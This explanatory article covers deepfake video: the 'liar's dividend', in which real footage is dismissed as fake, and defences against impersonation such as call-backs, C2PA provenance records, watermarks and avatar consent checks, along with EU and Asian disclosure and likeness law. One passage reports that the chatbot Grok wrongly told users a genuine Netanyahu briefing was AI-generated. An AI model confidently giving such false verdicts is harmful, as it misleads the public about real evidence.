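Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they can also reject genuine video. On 11 March 2026, during Israel and the United States' war with Iran, a post on X appeared to show the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, lying injured on rubble. PolitiFact found signs of AI, including two rescue workers who seemed to merge. The next day Netanyahu gave a real video press briefing, but social media users claimed that he was dead and the briefing was fake, and shared a screenshot in which one hand seemed to have six fingers.

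The chatbot Grok told users that the footage of Netanyahu was AI-generated and gave his six fingers as evidence. According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, the extra finger was the bulge of his palm. Counting fingers had been common advice for spotting AI images, and here it led people to reject a real video. Netanyahu then posted another video to prove that he was alive. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says that "the risk cuts both ways".

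An official can create similar doubt without naming a specific video. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that he did not identify the images. Some may well have been fake, but nobody could check his claim, and viewers could apply it to any real recording they disliked.

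Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty politician gets from such doubt. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real scandal, and some then read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The main result, according to Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, was that the false claim preserved more support than an apology or silence. The claim worked less well when the scandal was on video.

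The protection that video gives may not last. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) describe the video results as inconclusive. Politicians who only suggested that nobody could know what was true gained no support, but accusing opponents of a smear showed some signs of working. Grohmann and colleagues also note that the reasoning depends on people readily believing what they see, which is less certain now that many have watched convincing fakes.

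### Calling back on a known number

An employee can check a request by ending the conversation and calling the supposed sender on a number the company already had. Even a perfect fake face doesn't help the impersonator, because the call goes to the real person. For this reason, the Singapore police advise businesses to confirm transfers directly through "established communication channels".

The check fails if the employee calls a number given in the suspicious message. It can also fail if criminals have taken over the real number. In a SIM swap, they trick a phone company into moving someone's service to their own device. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025. Calling a second colleague as well would help, since the criminals would have to control both numbers.

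The more common problem is that the check comes too late. In the Arup case and Singapore's US$36.3 million fraud, checking with the real company exposed the deception only after the money had been sent. The scammers in the 2025 Singapore case used a non-disclosure agreement and a fake lawyer, which discouraged the victim from asking colleagues. A company can avoid relying on one employee's suspicion by requiring a call-back for every large payment, including those the chief executive appears to have requested.

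Calling back does not help when the victim has no way to reach the real person. The victim of a romance scam has no independently known number for the woman, and few people can ring a celebrity about an investment advertisement. In those cases, the victim has to check the investment itself, for example by contacting the financial regulator.

### Questions and movements during the call

Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head up, down, left and right, and to watch for anything abnormal. They also suggest asking questions that test the caller's identity. Either request should expose a recording, because it can't respond. A scammer can still blame a poor connection or end the meeting, and people should treat either as a reason to call back.

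Asking a caller to turn their head is a weak test for a live face swap. The operator can do so, and the victim still has to judge whether the picture looks wrong, which people do poorly. A good face swap may pass, and a genuine caller on a slow connection may look distorted.

A question that only the real person could answer works better, because the caller has to supply information as well as a face. But many personal details are public, and a criminal who has read someone's email may know private ones. Families and companies can agree on a code word in advance, although it stops working once anyone reveals it. Questions give little protection in a romance scam, because the scammer invents the person and can invent the answers too.

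### Signed provenance records

C2PA is an open technical standard for recording where a file came from. The name stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. The record can include which camera or program made a video, when it was made, and how it was later edited.

A camera that supports C2PA calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the video data. It puts the hash in the record, which it signs with a secret digital key. A viewer's program later recalculates the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature. If someone has redrawn the speaker's mouth, the hashes no longer match. Editing software that supports the standard can add a new signed record describing the change and link it to the old one.

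Signing a video is most useful for showing that real footage is real. If a government published a signed original of a press briefing, journalists would have more reliable evidence than the appearance of a speaker's fingers. However, people who distrusted the government could also distrust its signature.

Taking a screenshot, re-recording the screen or uploading to some websites can remove the record. Most genuine video has never had one, so a missing record is not evidence of a fake. A valid signature doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a camera pointed at a screen will correctly sign a recording of a deepfake. Ordinary video calls usually have no such record that participants can check, so C2PA would not have helped the employee at Arup.

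### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to the picture or sound and that matching software can find later. In Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), OpenAI's Verify tool found a watermark from SynthID, a system Google DeepMind developed. The watermark showed that the video came from OpenAI's tools, so the fact-checkers did not need to find a visual fault in the bear.

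False alarms can be extremely rare. Suppose a simple watermark hides 64 bits (ones and zeros), and the checking program requires at least 52 to match, which leaves room for damage from compression. Each bit in an unmarked video has a 50% chance of matching by accident, so the chance of a false alarm is

$$\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{k=52}^{64}\binom{64}{k} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in 4.4 million. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of real videos makes over 40,000 times as many mistakes. The watermark avoids the problem of rare fakes because the program looks for something that the generator put there on purpose.

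A watermark check finds only fakes from generators that add the mark, and anyone can run Wav2Lip on their own computer without adding one. Heavy editing or deliberate attacks can also damage a watermark, and the checking program has to know which system to look for. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a video is real. Someone could also run real footage through a marking tool to make it appear AI-generated, then use the result to discredit the original. A watermark shows only that AI was involved, so an authorised translation and a fraudulent endorsement could have the same mark.

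### Consent checks by avatar companies

Companies that sell custom avatars can ask for permission before they copy someone. They commonly have the person record a short consent statement, then compare the face and voice in it with those in the footage the customer uploaded. Requiring a new phrase for each request prevents the customer from reusing an old recording.

An impersonator could try to fake the consent video with another talking-face system. The company would then have to detect the fake, but unlike a fraud victim, it can require a live recording, ask for identity documents and take its time. Its records may also help police trace a customer who passes these checks with a fake.

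An actor who agrees to be copied for training videos may still object to the avatar delivering a political message or promoting a doubtful investment, so companies also need rules on what an avatar can say. These safeguards do not restrain people who run freely available software themselves.

### Dubbing and accessibility

The same methods have ordinary, harmless uses. Lip-sync editing can improve a dubbed film, or correct a misspoken phrase without calling the speaker back to the studio. The person in the video has usually agreed to the edit, and the publisher has no reason to hide it.

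Better lip movement could also help people who are deaf or hard of hearing. Conventional dubbing leaves the mouth forming words in the original language, which does not help a lip-reader who knows only the new one. Accuracy matters more for this audience than in entertainment, because a missing lip closure on a *p* that a hearing viewer may see as a small blemish can make a lip-reader mistake one word for another. Good scores from lip-reading programs cannot replace tests with people who lip-read.

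People who cannot speak, or who don't want to appear on camera, can use a speech-driven avatar with a synthetic voice. If callers come to treat any generated face as a sign of fraud, they will wrongly suspect these users. A call-back avoids this problem because it verifies the request whether or not the face is generated.

### Disclosure and likeness law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has regulated disclosure since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) sets out two relevant duties. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must add machine-readable marks to generated or manipulated content. Deployers, those who use the systems professionally, must tell people when they are seeing a deepfake. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the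 marking duty.

A wider revision of the Act delayed other rules, but the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the transparency duties went ahead. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Content published before August needs no new label.

The Act covers lip-sync editing because, under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), it applies to existing recordings that AI has altered, even if most of the material is human-made. Where a video has sound, providers must mark both the sound and the picture. To satisfy the Act, they must also supply a means of detecting the marks.

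The marking requirement has exceptions for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter the material or its meaning. Altering a speaker's mouth to match new words would be hard to fit under either. Film studios have to mark only the finished output, not intermediate versions that stay within production. The Commission also exempts some real-time content that nobody keeps, which may limit how much marking helps on live calls.

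Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, calls the Commission's approach to defining deepfakes strict. But Paul, Weiss, a third firm, explains that Article 50 requires transparency about AI and does not ban its use. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Fraudsters have no reason to label their videos, so the duties will probably help mainly by getting more commercial tools to leave a detectable mark.

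Mainland China has required labels on AI-generated text, sound and pictures since 1 September 2025. Hong Kong has no equivalent law. The Hong Kong government's *Regulating use of AI-generated synthetic content*, a July 2026 reply to legislators, recommends labels in voluntary guidance and describes a review of existing legislation.

Even when a video is labelled, its maker may not have had the right to use someone's face. In Hong Kong, a celebrity whose likeness appears in a false endorsement may be able to sue for passing off, which means misleading customers in a way that damages someone's goodwill. This suits a famous person in an advertisement better than a private individual in a humiliating video. In the United States, much of the law on likeness varies by state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects voices as well as images. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025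 covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.
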